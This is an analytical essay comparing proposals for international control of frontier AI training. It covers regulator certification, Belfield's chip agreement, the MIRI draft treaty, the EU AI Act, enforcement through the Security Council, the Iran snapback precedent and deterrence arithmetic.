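The United States and Russia could inspect each other's missile bases without an international body because only two countries were involved. Many countries have AI chips, and most of them could not afford to inspect all the others, so plans for controlling frontier AI usually include some kind of global body. The plans, none of which has been carried out, differ mainly in how much of national regulators' work they would move to that body. At one extreme, it would audit governments but not oversee companies. At the other, it would be the only organisation allowed to build the most powerful models.

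### Certifying regulators instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would leave the regulation of companies to national governments. The organization would set minimum standards and certify each country whose laws met them and whose regulator could enforce them. An American company, for example, would deal only with American officials, and the global body would check on those officials.

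The idea comes largely from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration, though, can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country falls short of ICAO standards. China and the EU have related rules, so governments have good reason to take the audits seriously. Shipping works similarly, since ports can detain or turn away ships from countries with bad audits.

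For AI, members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. Certification could require each member to write these trade bans into its law. Normally, a government that punishes a country for breaking the rules bears costs that it would rather leave to others. Under this requirement, a government that wanted to spare the rule-breaker would have to change its own law first. But if a very large market left the scheme, other members might quickly drop their bans too.

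The standards could require each country to issue separate licences for frontier models trained with more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. FLOP are the arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run. A data-centre operator that rented chips to an unlicensed company could lose its own licence. A country without enough trained staff could ask the global body to inspect companies on its behalf, but would still have to impose any penalties itself. ICAO gives similar help. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, its staff and experts from four other countries went there to train officials.

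The best evidence for this approach comes from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. So publicity and the threat of lost business can change laws. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to tell whether these pressures have reduced money laundering. Countries could likewise pass excellent AI laws that nobody enforces.

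The import ban is the weakest part of the scheme. A customs officer can recognise an aeroplane, but cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified AI model to help design a car part. A ban on selling chips would be easier to enforce.

### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies much more on chips. He also starts with national regulators but would add an international agency, an agreement on chips, and a joint project to build the most advanced models.

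Companies would first tell their national government about large training runs in advance. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need permission to start. They would also have to protect their models better against theft, report how they used their chips, and let outsiders test models before release. When Belfield wrote this, an American executive order already required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and he expected such rules to grow stricter. President Trump revoked the order four months later, removing the reporting requirement that the scheme was meant to build on.

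An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would align national rules, check that countries and companies followed them, and help share the benefits of AI. Unlike the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose, it would monitor companies and data centres directly, though Belfield regards this as a difference of degree. The agency would start with unintrusive checks, such as comparing what companies published with what they had promised. Auditors could also send a puzzle to a randomly chosen chip over the internet. A late answer might mean the chip was busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditors would learn nothing about the content of its work. Visits to data centres would come last. The IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to settle its model agreement on inspections, which is discouraging because AI changes every few months.

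Under the third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that followed the agency's rules. Each chip would have its own identity number in a register. Reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the register. Future chips could include further controls. A chip's location limits how fast it can answer a signal, so a slow reply might reveal that someone had smuggled it abroad. Another type of chip would stop working unless an outside authority kept renewing its permission.

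This is a strong incentive, because buyers constantly need newer chips and have few places to get them. Belfield points out that each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would pool their money and chips in a joint project to train frontier models. The closest precedent is the F-35 fighter jet, which was funded by several allies and became notorious for delays and overspending. Belfield compares the joint project with private and purely national ones on seven qualities. He ranks it best on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility.

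The four institutions fit together well, but China would probably be outside all of them except the first. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, and expects the agency to consist of American allies. He leaves agreements with adversaries to the joint project's last phase. Until then, the scheme would put pressure on countries that need Western chips, but China, one of the two countries most able to train a dangerous model, would have a strong reason to make its own chips.

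### Direct limits on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation, wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. In November 2025 its staff published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They think racing to build superintelligence could well end in human extinction and that a halt might have to last for decades. They admit that governments are not yet willing to sign anything like it. The draft is still useful to people who find its premise too gloomy, because it sets out in unusual detail who would do what.

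| Computation used | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Developers need no permission. |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers need approval, and inspectors can monitor the run. |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a finished model | Banned |

These limits are strict. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Belfield's figures, twenty times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, but further training would be limited, because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and nobody can recall the publicly downloadable ones.

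Two organs would run the agreement. The Executive Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. The Coalition Technical Body, under a director-general appointed by the council, would track chips, check how their owners used them, and propose changes to the limits. Other countries could join the agreement but would have no vote. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes a different version, in which all members would meet in a conference and a council of fifteen would decide by majority. Five of the council's seats would go to the permanent members of the Security Council. The two-country council is closer to the real distribution of power, but under it more than 190 governments would be expected to obey rules on which they could not vote.

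Most of the daily work would stay with states. Within 120 days, each government would have to find every group of chips on its territory with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. The government would make the owners keep these clusters in declared buildings and would send the technical body a register of them, updated every 90 days. It would also have to:

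- ban runs over the limit and report the permitted ones in advance;
- give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips;
- set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers and punish forbidden research;
- protect whistleblowers, and offer asylum to those from other countries.

The technical body would have no spies or satellites of its own, so it would rely on members' intelligence services to find hidden data centres. It would coordinate inspections of declared ones. Inspectors could install cameras, measure the power supply, or repeat a sample of the declared work to check that the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training a model needs far more communication between chips than running one. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

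### How long a small cluster would take

The limit of 16 chips makes sense only in combination with the limit on training. The time that a cluster needs is

total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second for each chip × share of that speed achieved in practice).

An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in FP8, a number format that trades precision for speed. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 50% of that speed is a realistic but optimistic assumption. Sixteen chips would then perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, reaching 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. In FP16, a more precise format that runs at half the speed, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take about four years.

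So a small company that ignored the rules could do some training without approval, but would take a very long time to reach the banned level. Larger clusters are a greater concern because they would reach it sooner. The last column shows how easy Scher and colleagues think each would be to find.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Hard |
| 100 | 4 months | Becoming hard |
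| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the limit in under two weeks, and foreign intelligence services might never notice it. A government that wanted to find such a cluster at home could search sales records, question technicians and send in the police. The limit of 16 chips therefore protects well against private cheats in a country whose government is honest, but much less well against a government that is cheating.

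Members could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to open it within 24 hours. But the council must first approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States could block an inspection in Nevada, and China could block one in Inner Mongolia. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting the two countries run their own verification, though satellites cannot show what a chip is computing.

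The certification scheme also has a gap. Its example threshold for licensing data centres is about 1,000 chips. If the chips were H100s, a data centre just below that size could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days. The run would still need a licence, but the data centre's operator would have no duty to report it.

### An international monopoly

An alternative to a training limit, which bars everyone from the most dangerous work, is to let only one international body do it. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) think this option, popular among scholars and officials early in the nuclear age, is worth reconsidering.

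They reach this conclusion by rejecting the alternatives. National standards work poorly when countries compete by loosening them. Stopping the spread of a technology while agreeing on norms for its use has a strong precedent in nuclear weapons, but may be less effective for AI. Verified limits on development, like those in the MIRI draft, would address more of the risks. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This is a serious objection to the draft, and the draft's supporters can only reply that leaders have never faced a danger quite like this one.

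A monopoly on training large models would require less intrusive monitoring. If only one laboratory may train them, any large run elsewhere is a violation, and inspectors do not have to study the code or guess at its purpose. The Baruch Plan rested on the same reasoning. A monopoly would reduce monitoring less for AI than for uranium mines, though, because companies and hospitals everywhere would still need big data centres to run finished models, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was using them for training.

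Giving a global body a monopoly could mean a loss of national sovereignty. Governments would depend on a body they did not control for what might be the most valuable technology in the world, and they would have no models of their own to use if they fell out with it. Belfield's joint project would be a partial monopoly, since it would eventually absorb the remaining Western projects. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to say which of a monopoly, verified limits or a ban on the technology's spread is most feasible. A monopoly needs the most trust between rivals at the outset, so it is the least likely of the three to come first.

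### One training run under two systems

Suppose an American company wants to train a model for hospitals that can read scans, patient records and medical research. It plans to use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 2,000 H100s about twelve days. Hardly any training run would go through both procedures, because with the suggested thresholds, certification would begin to require a licence at roughly the point where the MIRI draft bans nearly all training. This run could go through both if the model counted as a frontier model under the certification system and qualified for the medical exception under the MIRI draft.

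| Step | Certification | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The company sends the US regulator details of its method, data and hardware. The company or an outside tester assesses the risks. | The technical body decides whether to grant the exception, and the US or China can veto it. Its staff review the code and data under supervision. |
| Permission to start | The US regulator licenses the model. The company and the data centre also need licences. | American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve in writing. |
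| Training | The US regulator checks that the run uses the declared hardware. | Inspectors monitor the chips, and the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model. |
| Stopping the run | The US regulator can withdraw a licence. | The technical body can order a pause. |
| Testing | The company or outside testers examine the model, using common standards. | The technical body can run its own tests. |
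| Release | The US regulator controls who has access and how the company secures the model. | The company needs no separate licence, but large clusters that run the model stay under monitoring. |

Under certification, no foreign official sees the company's secrets or has any say in the run. The global body only audits how well the American regulator does its job. If the regulator wrongly approved a dangerous model, other countries might learn of it at the next audit, long after the release. They could then restrict trade with the United States, but they could not undo the release.

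The draft lets outsiders stop the run before any harm is done. It also gives a Chinese official inside an American data centre the power to refuse permission. China might use that power to hold back a competitor, but it would have to expect the same treatment, because an American inspector would have to approve every Chinese run of this size. That might keep both sides reasonable, or it might stop both countries from training anything.

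The draft is less clear about who would see the company's secrets. It protects training data from copying, forbids inspectors to take data away, and denies governments access to models they did not train. But it also requires the technical body to give the American and Chinese governments all information relevant to compliance, which would plainly include the company's training code. Negotiators would have to decide which rule takes precedence, and American developers would be unlikely to accept the draft until they did.

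Certification is probably enough for most frontier models, and it is much easier to accept. But some foreign check is worth the friction before a training run that could cause irreversible harm, because an audit afterwards would come too late.

### How the European Union shares supervision

The European Union already divides supervision of AI between a central office and national authorities. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most of the products that use those models, such as software that sorts job applications.

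The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Belfield describes a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶, as the emerging standard. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the EU threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

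Europe's experience with privacy law suggests why a central office for the largest developers is useful. Under that law, a company answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its European headquarters. For many American technology companies this is Ireland, which has a strong interest in keeping them. In December 2020 the Irish authority proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other national authorities objected, a European board told Ireland to reconsider, and the final fine, in 2021, was €225 million. A global body that only certified regulators would find failures of this kind harder to catch, because it would be much less involved in individual cases.

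The AI Act reaches developers in California because they want European customers. Certification would work in much the same way, through access to markets, and would have the same limit. The Commission can keep a model out of Europe, but it does not license training runs and cannot stop one in another country. The act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. And the EU has courts whose judgments its members generally obey. That took decades to achieve, even among countries that trusted each other far more than the United States trusts China.

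### Lax regulators, secrets and armies

Even a leading national regulator can fail, although people usually worry more about those in small or poor countries. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, left much of the safety checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. After two crashes killed 346 people, China grounded the plane in March 2019, and the United States did so two days later, after most other countries had acted. The international system still worked because each country could ban the plane from its airspace, but a dangerous AI model or an engineered pathogen would be harder to keep out.

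Trager and colleagues propose testing what a regulator achieves as well as what its laws require, and letting countries run their own checks on one another. Both would help, but the auditors would still get most of their information about companies from the regulator they were auditing. The global body could improve on this modestly by visiting a few randomly chosen data centres each year with national inspectors. It would then have some evidence of its own without taking over the regulator's work.

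Companies and their governments would resist even this, because they fear losing secrets. Trager and colleagues regard national regulators as a firewall, because foreign officials cannot leak what they have never seen. But whoever sets the standards needs to know the latest methods. If one company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, the global body would need to know that its thresholds were out of date, but telling it might alert every competitor.

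The IAEA faced a similar problem when it began to use intelligence from member states. It limited the information to a few staff, had them sign confidentiality agreements, and let governments brief the director general in private. A global body for AI could do the same, or adopt a standard on a government's advice without hearing the technical reasons. The other members might reasonably suspect that such a standard mainly suited the government that proposed it. Trager and colleagues do not expect these methods to solve the problem completely. For checking chips, as opposed to setting standards, Belfield's puzzles are a better answer because they reveal so little information.

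Military projects are the largest gap. Trager and colleagues exclude any AI that a state builds directly for its armed forces or intelligence services. They argue that private companies lead the field, that arms control is slow, and that experience with civilian rules will make military ones easier later. Starting with civilian AI is sensible, but a government that disliked the rules could move a training run to an army data centre.

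The MIRI draft covers military clusters, with more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners. Its best tool is tracking new chips from the factory. If a country had received 500,000 chips and could account for only 400,000, other governments would know that 100,000 were missing without entering a military base. They would not know what the missing chips were being used for, and the method would fail if the country had its own secret factory. Scher and colleagues think such a factory would be hard to hide because chip production is complex. They are probably right about the most advanced chips, at least for now.

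### Thresholds that go out of date

Regulators count computation because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. But the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling as developers improve their methods. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that it falls by two-thirds each year.

At that rate, the 16 unregistered chips that now need two years to match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need eight months one year from now, 81 days after two years, and 27 days after three. To preserve the two-year delay, the registration limit would have to fall from 16 chips to five in the first year, to fewer than two in the second, and to less than one in the third. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

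The draft would restrict the research itself. The technical body would decide which work on more efficient training or better chips to ban and which to monitor, and approved runs could use only methods on its list. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as drug discovery. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limits from becoming less effective over time. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

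The ban on research is the least convincing part of the draft. A few people with ordinary computers can make progress on an algorithm, and an inspector who interviewed them would have trouble proving it. AI models can also do some of the research. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models could not speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Models have since taken on a growing share of research at the leading companies, and inspectors would now have to check what people use finished models for, which is much harder. But without a research ban, any fixed limit on computation will protect people for only a few years.

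Proposals differ even on whether thresholds should rise or fall over time. Belfield says they should rise, so that they always apply to only the few largest training runs. Scher and colleagues would lower theirs as methods improved. Raising the threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but the models below it become more and more capable. If the threshold falls instead, the permitted level of danger stays the same, but the rules cover more and more harmless work and would eventually apply to home computers. A rising threshold is reasonable for licensing if the newest models are the main worry, but a ban on a particular level of danger needs a falling one.

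Somebody also needs the authority to make the change. Trager and colleagues suggest that a private or partly private organisation could revise standards faster than a body of governments. Such an organisation may suit technical tests, but few governments would let it decide how large a model their companies may train. The MIRI draft would let the director-general change a limit at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

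Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as a safeguard against pressure to loosen the rules. But it would also let either country block a tightening, and an unchanged limit permits more capable models as methods improve. If progress continued at the estimated rate and the two countries could not agree for two years, a developer could stay within the old limit and build a model that would have taken nine times the permitted computation at the start of that period.

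The EU has a better default, because the Commission can change the AI Act's threshold and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a set period. A global agreement could go further and lower its limit each year by the estimated gain in training efficiency. Trager and colleagues note that regulators can estimate this gain by comparing the computation used to train each model with its test scores, without seeing anyone's algorithms. Countries that wanted to stop a reduction would need enough votes to block it.

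## Punishing breaches: who decides and who acts

A government or company may exceed even a carefully negotiated limit on AI training. Enforcement then involves four separate acts: establishing what happened, ruling officially that it broke the agreement, choosing a penalty, and carrying it out.

In Iran's case, different actors found the breach, reported it and restored sanctions, and the sanctions came before the report. IAEA inspectors found the breach, and the agency's board declared it in June 2025. The IAEA's statute obliges the board to report such a finding to the Security Council, as the UK government (2026) reminded it, but the board twice delayed the report to give Iran more time. It voted to send the report, its first on Iran in 20 years, only in September 2026 (Murphy, 2026). Three European governments had restored UN sanctions almost a year earlier, through a procedure that did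 not depend on the board. Russia still denies that the sanctions legally exist.

| Act | Iran's nuclear breach | A company's illegal training run | A government's own illegal run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | IAEA inspectors | National inspectors | The global body, and other countries' intelligence services |
| Declaring | IAEA board, by majority | National regulator or court | The global body's members, or a tribunal |
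| Choosing the penalty | Security Council | National court | The treaty's members or text, or the Security Council |
| Carrying it out | UN member states | National police | Other governments |

If a company breaks the limit and its government is honest, that country can find the breach, declare it, order a penalty and carry it out, and a global body only has to check that this happens. When a government orders or tolerates the breach, outsiders have to find and declare it. But national governments always have to carry out the penalty, even if the Security Council orders it, because customs officers, bank regulators and soldiers work for them.

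Separating inspection from punishment helps protect the findings, because inspectors who also chose the penalties would come under pressure to soften their findings whenever a penalty looked dangerous. But every handover is also a chance to stall. Fifteen months passed between the board's ruling on Iran and its report to the Council. By comparison, 10,000 H100 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, in 28 hours. That draft gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, while the chemical weapons treaty allows ten days. Even five days would be too slow to stop a run already under way, so someone needs the power to order a pause before anyone has declared a breach.

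### The ladder of penalties

| Penalty | Who has the legal power today | Who has the practical means today |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Any government or organisation | Governments with good intelligence, researchers and journalists |
| Loss of voting rights or benefits | Members of an organisation whose treaty allows it | Nobody for AI, because there is no AI organisation to suspend a country from |
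| Denial of chips and services | Governments that control exports | Mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and their companies |
| Trade sanctions | Each government over its own trade, or the Security Council for all UN members | Large markets and financial centres |
| Seizure or shutdown | The government of the country where the computers are | That country's police and electricity suppliers |
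| Force | The Security Council, or a state defending itself against an armed attack | A few countries with long-range weapons |

The UN has the legal power to impose several of these penalties but almost no practical means of enforcing any of them. Even the membership penalties in its Charter are weak. The General Assembly can suspend or expel a member only if the Security Council recommends it, so a permanent member can veto its own expulsion.

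Denying a country new chips is the most useful penalty for AI breaches, but it works slowly because the chips the country already owns keep running. Its usefulness also depends on the target. American companies rely on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, so Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory punish the United States this way, but Taiwan relies on American protection and would be very unlikely to try.

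Trade sanctions have wider effects but cost more, because neighbours and trading partners also lose business. Article 50 of the UN Charter gives them only a right to consult the Security Council about their losses. That is one reason governments often apply sanctions half-heartedly. Seizing or switching off the computers would solve the problem directly, but without the host government's consent, outsiders would usually have to use force.

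### When the Charter allows force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans both the use and the threat of force. The two exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises under Chapter VII and self-defence against an armed attack, which can include defending an ally. A state that defends itself must immediately report its actions to the Council, and the right to self-defence lasts only until the Council has taken the necessary measures.

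Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a danger that might appear years later. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor and argued that it was defending itself against a future bomb. The Council, including the United States, condemned the attack unanimously but did not punish Israel. The exception fits a training run even less well, because the developer may not intend to attack anyone. The danger could come from an accident, and the Charter gives no right of self-defence against another country's carelessness.

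### The veto problem and four ways around it

The Security Council veto protects the United States and China, the two countries most able to breach a limit on frontier AI, and also the friends of the permanent members. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Council, with 23 of its 35 members in favour and only China, Russia and Niger against. The report opened the way to new penalties, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) judged them unlikely because China and Russia can veto them.

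Defenders of the veto reasonably argue that it keeps the Council from voting itself into a war with a nuclear-armed country. A vote to punish China would not make China obey, and might only commit other governments to a fight they could not win. But the veto also blocks mild measures that carry no risk of war. Amending the Charter to remove it would need the consent of all five permanent members, so most proposals try to work around it.

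Negotiators could write the penalties into the treaty, so that nobody has to vote on them. For example, one of the 35 members did not vote at the board's meeting on Iran because it was in arrears. No government had to accuse it, and its allies could not block the penalty. An AI treaty could likewise stop chip deliveries to any country that refused an inspection for more than, say, ten days. Automatic penalties suit breaches that are easy to establish, such as a refused visit or a missing report. They work badly for disputed breaches, because governments would still argue about whether a breach took place.

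Votes could be weighted, as they are at the International Monetary Fund, where they roughly follow members' financial contributions. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes there, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. Weighting votes by computing power would give the countries that most need restraining the same power to block decisions, or more. A better rule might require two majorities, one among the leading AI countries and one among everybody else, with the accused country unable to vote. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version of the MIRI draft with a fifteen-seat council, has a simpler rule, under which a bare majority of the council could find that any member, including a permanent member of the Security Council, had broken the treaty.

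A court could take the decision away from politicians. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States vetoed the resolution. The World Trade Organization avoids this problem because its rulings take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. If the loser still does not comply, the winner can raise tariffs on the loser's goods. This worked fairly well for two decades. Then the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 the appeal court has had too few to hear a case. A loser can now appeal to a court that cannot sit, which leaves the ruling without effect. A country that cannot veto rulings may therefore still be able to stop them by blocking the appointment of judges.

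The last remedy keeps the veto but reverses its effect, because penalties return unless the Council votes to stop them. Governments have tried this once, against Iran.

### The Iran snapback

During the talks on the 2015 nuclear deal, Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring UN sanctions back. Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect, therefore included a procedure that diplomats called the snapback:

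1. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
3. If that resolution failed, six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force automatically.

Normally all five permanent members have to accept new sanctions. Sievers and Daws (2015) explain in *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact* that under this provision, any one of them could restore the old sanctions by vetoing continued relief. John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, complained that other countries could later use the same device against the United States. Sievers and Daws reply that the snapback was part of a substantive resolution, which any permanent member could have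 vetoed, and that a future snapback would almost certainly be part of one too. They are right about the law, but this also means the device does little about the great powers, because a permanent member would have to agree in advance to a snapback against itself.

The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members said it had lost the right to use it, and the attempt failed. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which were still participants, gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the snapback if Iran let inspectors return, dealt with its stock of enriched uranium and resumed negotiations. On 19 September only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted to continue the relief, while nine members voted against and two abstained, so the resolution failed without a veto (Mishra, 2025, *UN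 Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed. The sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the procedure was due to expire.

Russia objected partly on legal grounds. Its ambassador argued that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and skipped its process for settling disputes. Britain replied that the snapback procedure required only a notification, and it was probably right about the wording of the resolution. China blamed the American withdrawal, which it said had left Iran no choice but to reduce its compliance, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. That complaint is harder to dismiss, because the snapback punished only Iran even though the United States had stopped keeping its side of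 the bargain first.

The snapback worked as its designers intended, because two permanent members opposed the sanctions and could not stop them, but it was much less successful at getting anyone to carry them out. The restored resolutions provided for a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, and Guterres proposed its members, but they were never approved. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate for a year, with eleven members in favour. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports Russia's argument that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025, so there was no legal basis even to hold the meeting. The sanctions still formally bind every UN member, but the Council has no experts of its own to report who is breaking them.

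Governments can publish their own reports on breaches if the UN stops doing so. A Russian veto ended the UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in March 2024, and a group of countries including the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom later set up its own monitoring team. France may do the same for Iran, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Such a team can publish evidence, but countries that already distrust the team's members can easily ignore that evidence.

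An AI treaty could copy the snapback with some changes. A snapback restores penalties that already exist, so the Security Council would first have to adopt penalties for breaking the AI limits and then suspend them for countries that complied. The same resolution should appoint the monitors and keep them in office until the Council votes to remove them, so that nobody can obstruct the penalties by blocking appointments. It should also allow penalties milder than full sanctions. Under Resolution 2231 a participant could restore all six resolutions or none of them, which is probably one reason the Europeans waited until the last few weeks to act.

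### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters a government if the government expects a breach to cost more than it gains. Suppose that others detect a breach with probability d, and punish a detected breach with probability q. If the gain is G and the country keeps it even when punished, the penalty P has to satisfy

d × q × P > G, so P > G ÷ (d × q).

If others detect 80% of breaches but punish only 30% of those they detect, a cheat faces punishment 24% of the time. To deter cheating, the penalty must then exceed about 4.2 times the gain, or $42 billion for a breach worth $10 billion. If they punish 90% of the breaches they detect, about 1.4 times the gain, or $14 billion, is enough.

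Better inspection alone would help much less. Even if inspectors caught every breach, with a 30% chance of punishment the penalty would still have to be 3.3 times the gain from a breach to deter it. Past a certain point, governments would do better to make punishment more reliable than to hire more inspectors. Raising the penalty may not work either, because harsher penalties usually do more harm to the governments that impose them, which makes those governments less likely to follow through.

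Taking away the country's gain greatly reduces the further penalty needed. If the punishment includes seizing the chips and deleting the illegal model, the country keeps its gain only when it escapes punishment. At the 90% rate, the further penalty then needs to be only about 0.4 times the gain. For AI, this depends on finding every copy of the model, and nobody could be sure they had found them all.

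The calculation fails for a state that expects a decisive lead, an advantage so large that no rival could resist it afterwards, because nobody could impose the penalty if the breach succeeded. Suppose a government values such a lead at $10 trillion, and the worst penalty others can impose after a failed attempt is $1 trillion. If it has a 20% chance of succeeding before anyone can stop it, the expected gain is $2 trillion. Even if others punish every failure, the expected penalty is only $0.8 trillion, so the government goes ahead.

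To deter a breach, the other governments would have to bring its chance of success below one in eleven, or about 9%. If the lead were worth $100 trillion, the chance would have to be below about 1%. These figures are invented, and no government could measure its chances so precisely. Early inspections and limits on chips deter a breach better than any fine, because they make it likely to fail. A government might also breach because it fears that a rival is about to take the lead. Larger penalties would do little to reduce that fear, but good inspections of the rival might.

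Scher and colleagues would dispute the $10 trillion, because they think a superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill its makers too. If every government believed this, deterrence would hardly be necessary. They want penalties mainly for governments that don't believe it.

### Countries that refuse to join or decide to leave

A treaty binds only the countries that accept it, so a government could avoid its penalties by not joining. The Security Council can impose duties on such a country, as it did with Resolution 1540, if no permanent member vetoes them. Without the Council, the treaty's members can still restrict trade with non-members. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did this for those chemicals, and every country in the UN eventually joined. The trade rule probably helped, although cheap substitutes and money for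 poorer countries did too.

Both versions of the MIRI draft would keep advanced chips from non-members. Under the version by Scher and colleagues, a country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice. During that year it would hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, or let inspectors confirm that it had permanently disabled them. This goes well beyond the NPT, which North Korea left while keeping its reactor and plutonium. The requirement would work against a country that imports its chips and wants to stay on good terms with the other members. A government leaving to build a superintelligence would be unlikely to surrender its chips first, and the other members would then have to choose between sanctions and force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

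### When a permanent member breaks the limit

Suppose the MIRI draft is in force and American intelligence concludes that China is secretly training a model far above the limit. The roles could be reversed. Under the two-country version, China could block the council from declaring a breach or imposing penalties, which include extra monitoring, the surrender of hardware and a call for sanctions. Under the fifteen-seat version, a majority could declare the breach, but China could still veto any action by the Security Council.

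Both versions therefore let countries act alone. Any party with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build a superintelligence may take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the country must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must also publish its reasons, targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

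The legal basis for such a strike is doubtful. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence, which is hard to apply to a training run, and under Article 103 the UN Charter overrides any other treaty that conflicts with it. China would have signed the draft, so it would arguably have consented to the strike in advance, but lawyers disagree about whether such consent is still valid if the government objects at the time. A country that never joined would not have consented, and the promise not to retaliate would not bind it.

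The larger danger is war between two countries with nuclear weapons. A government that has just lost its most valuable data centres is unlikely to keep a promise to treat the attack as friendly. A government that expects such an attack might also strike first.

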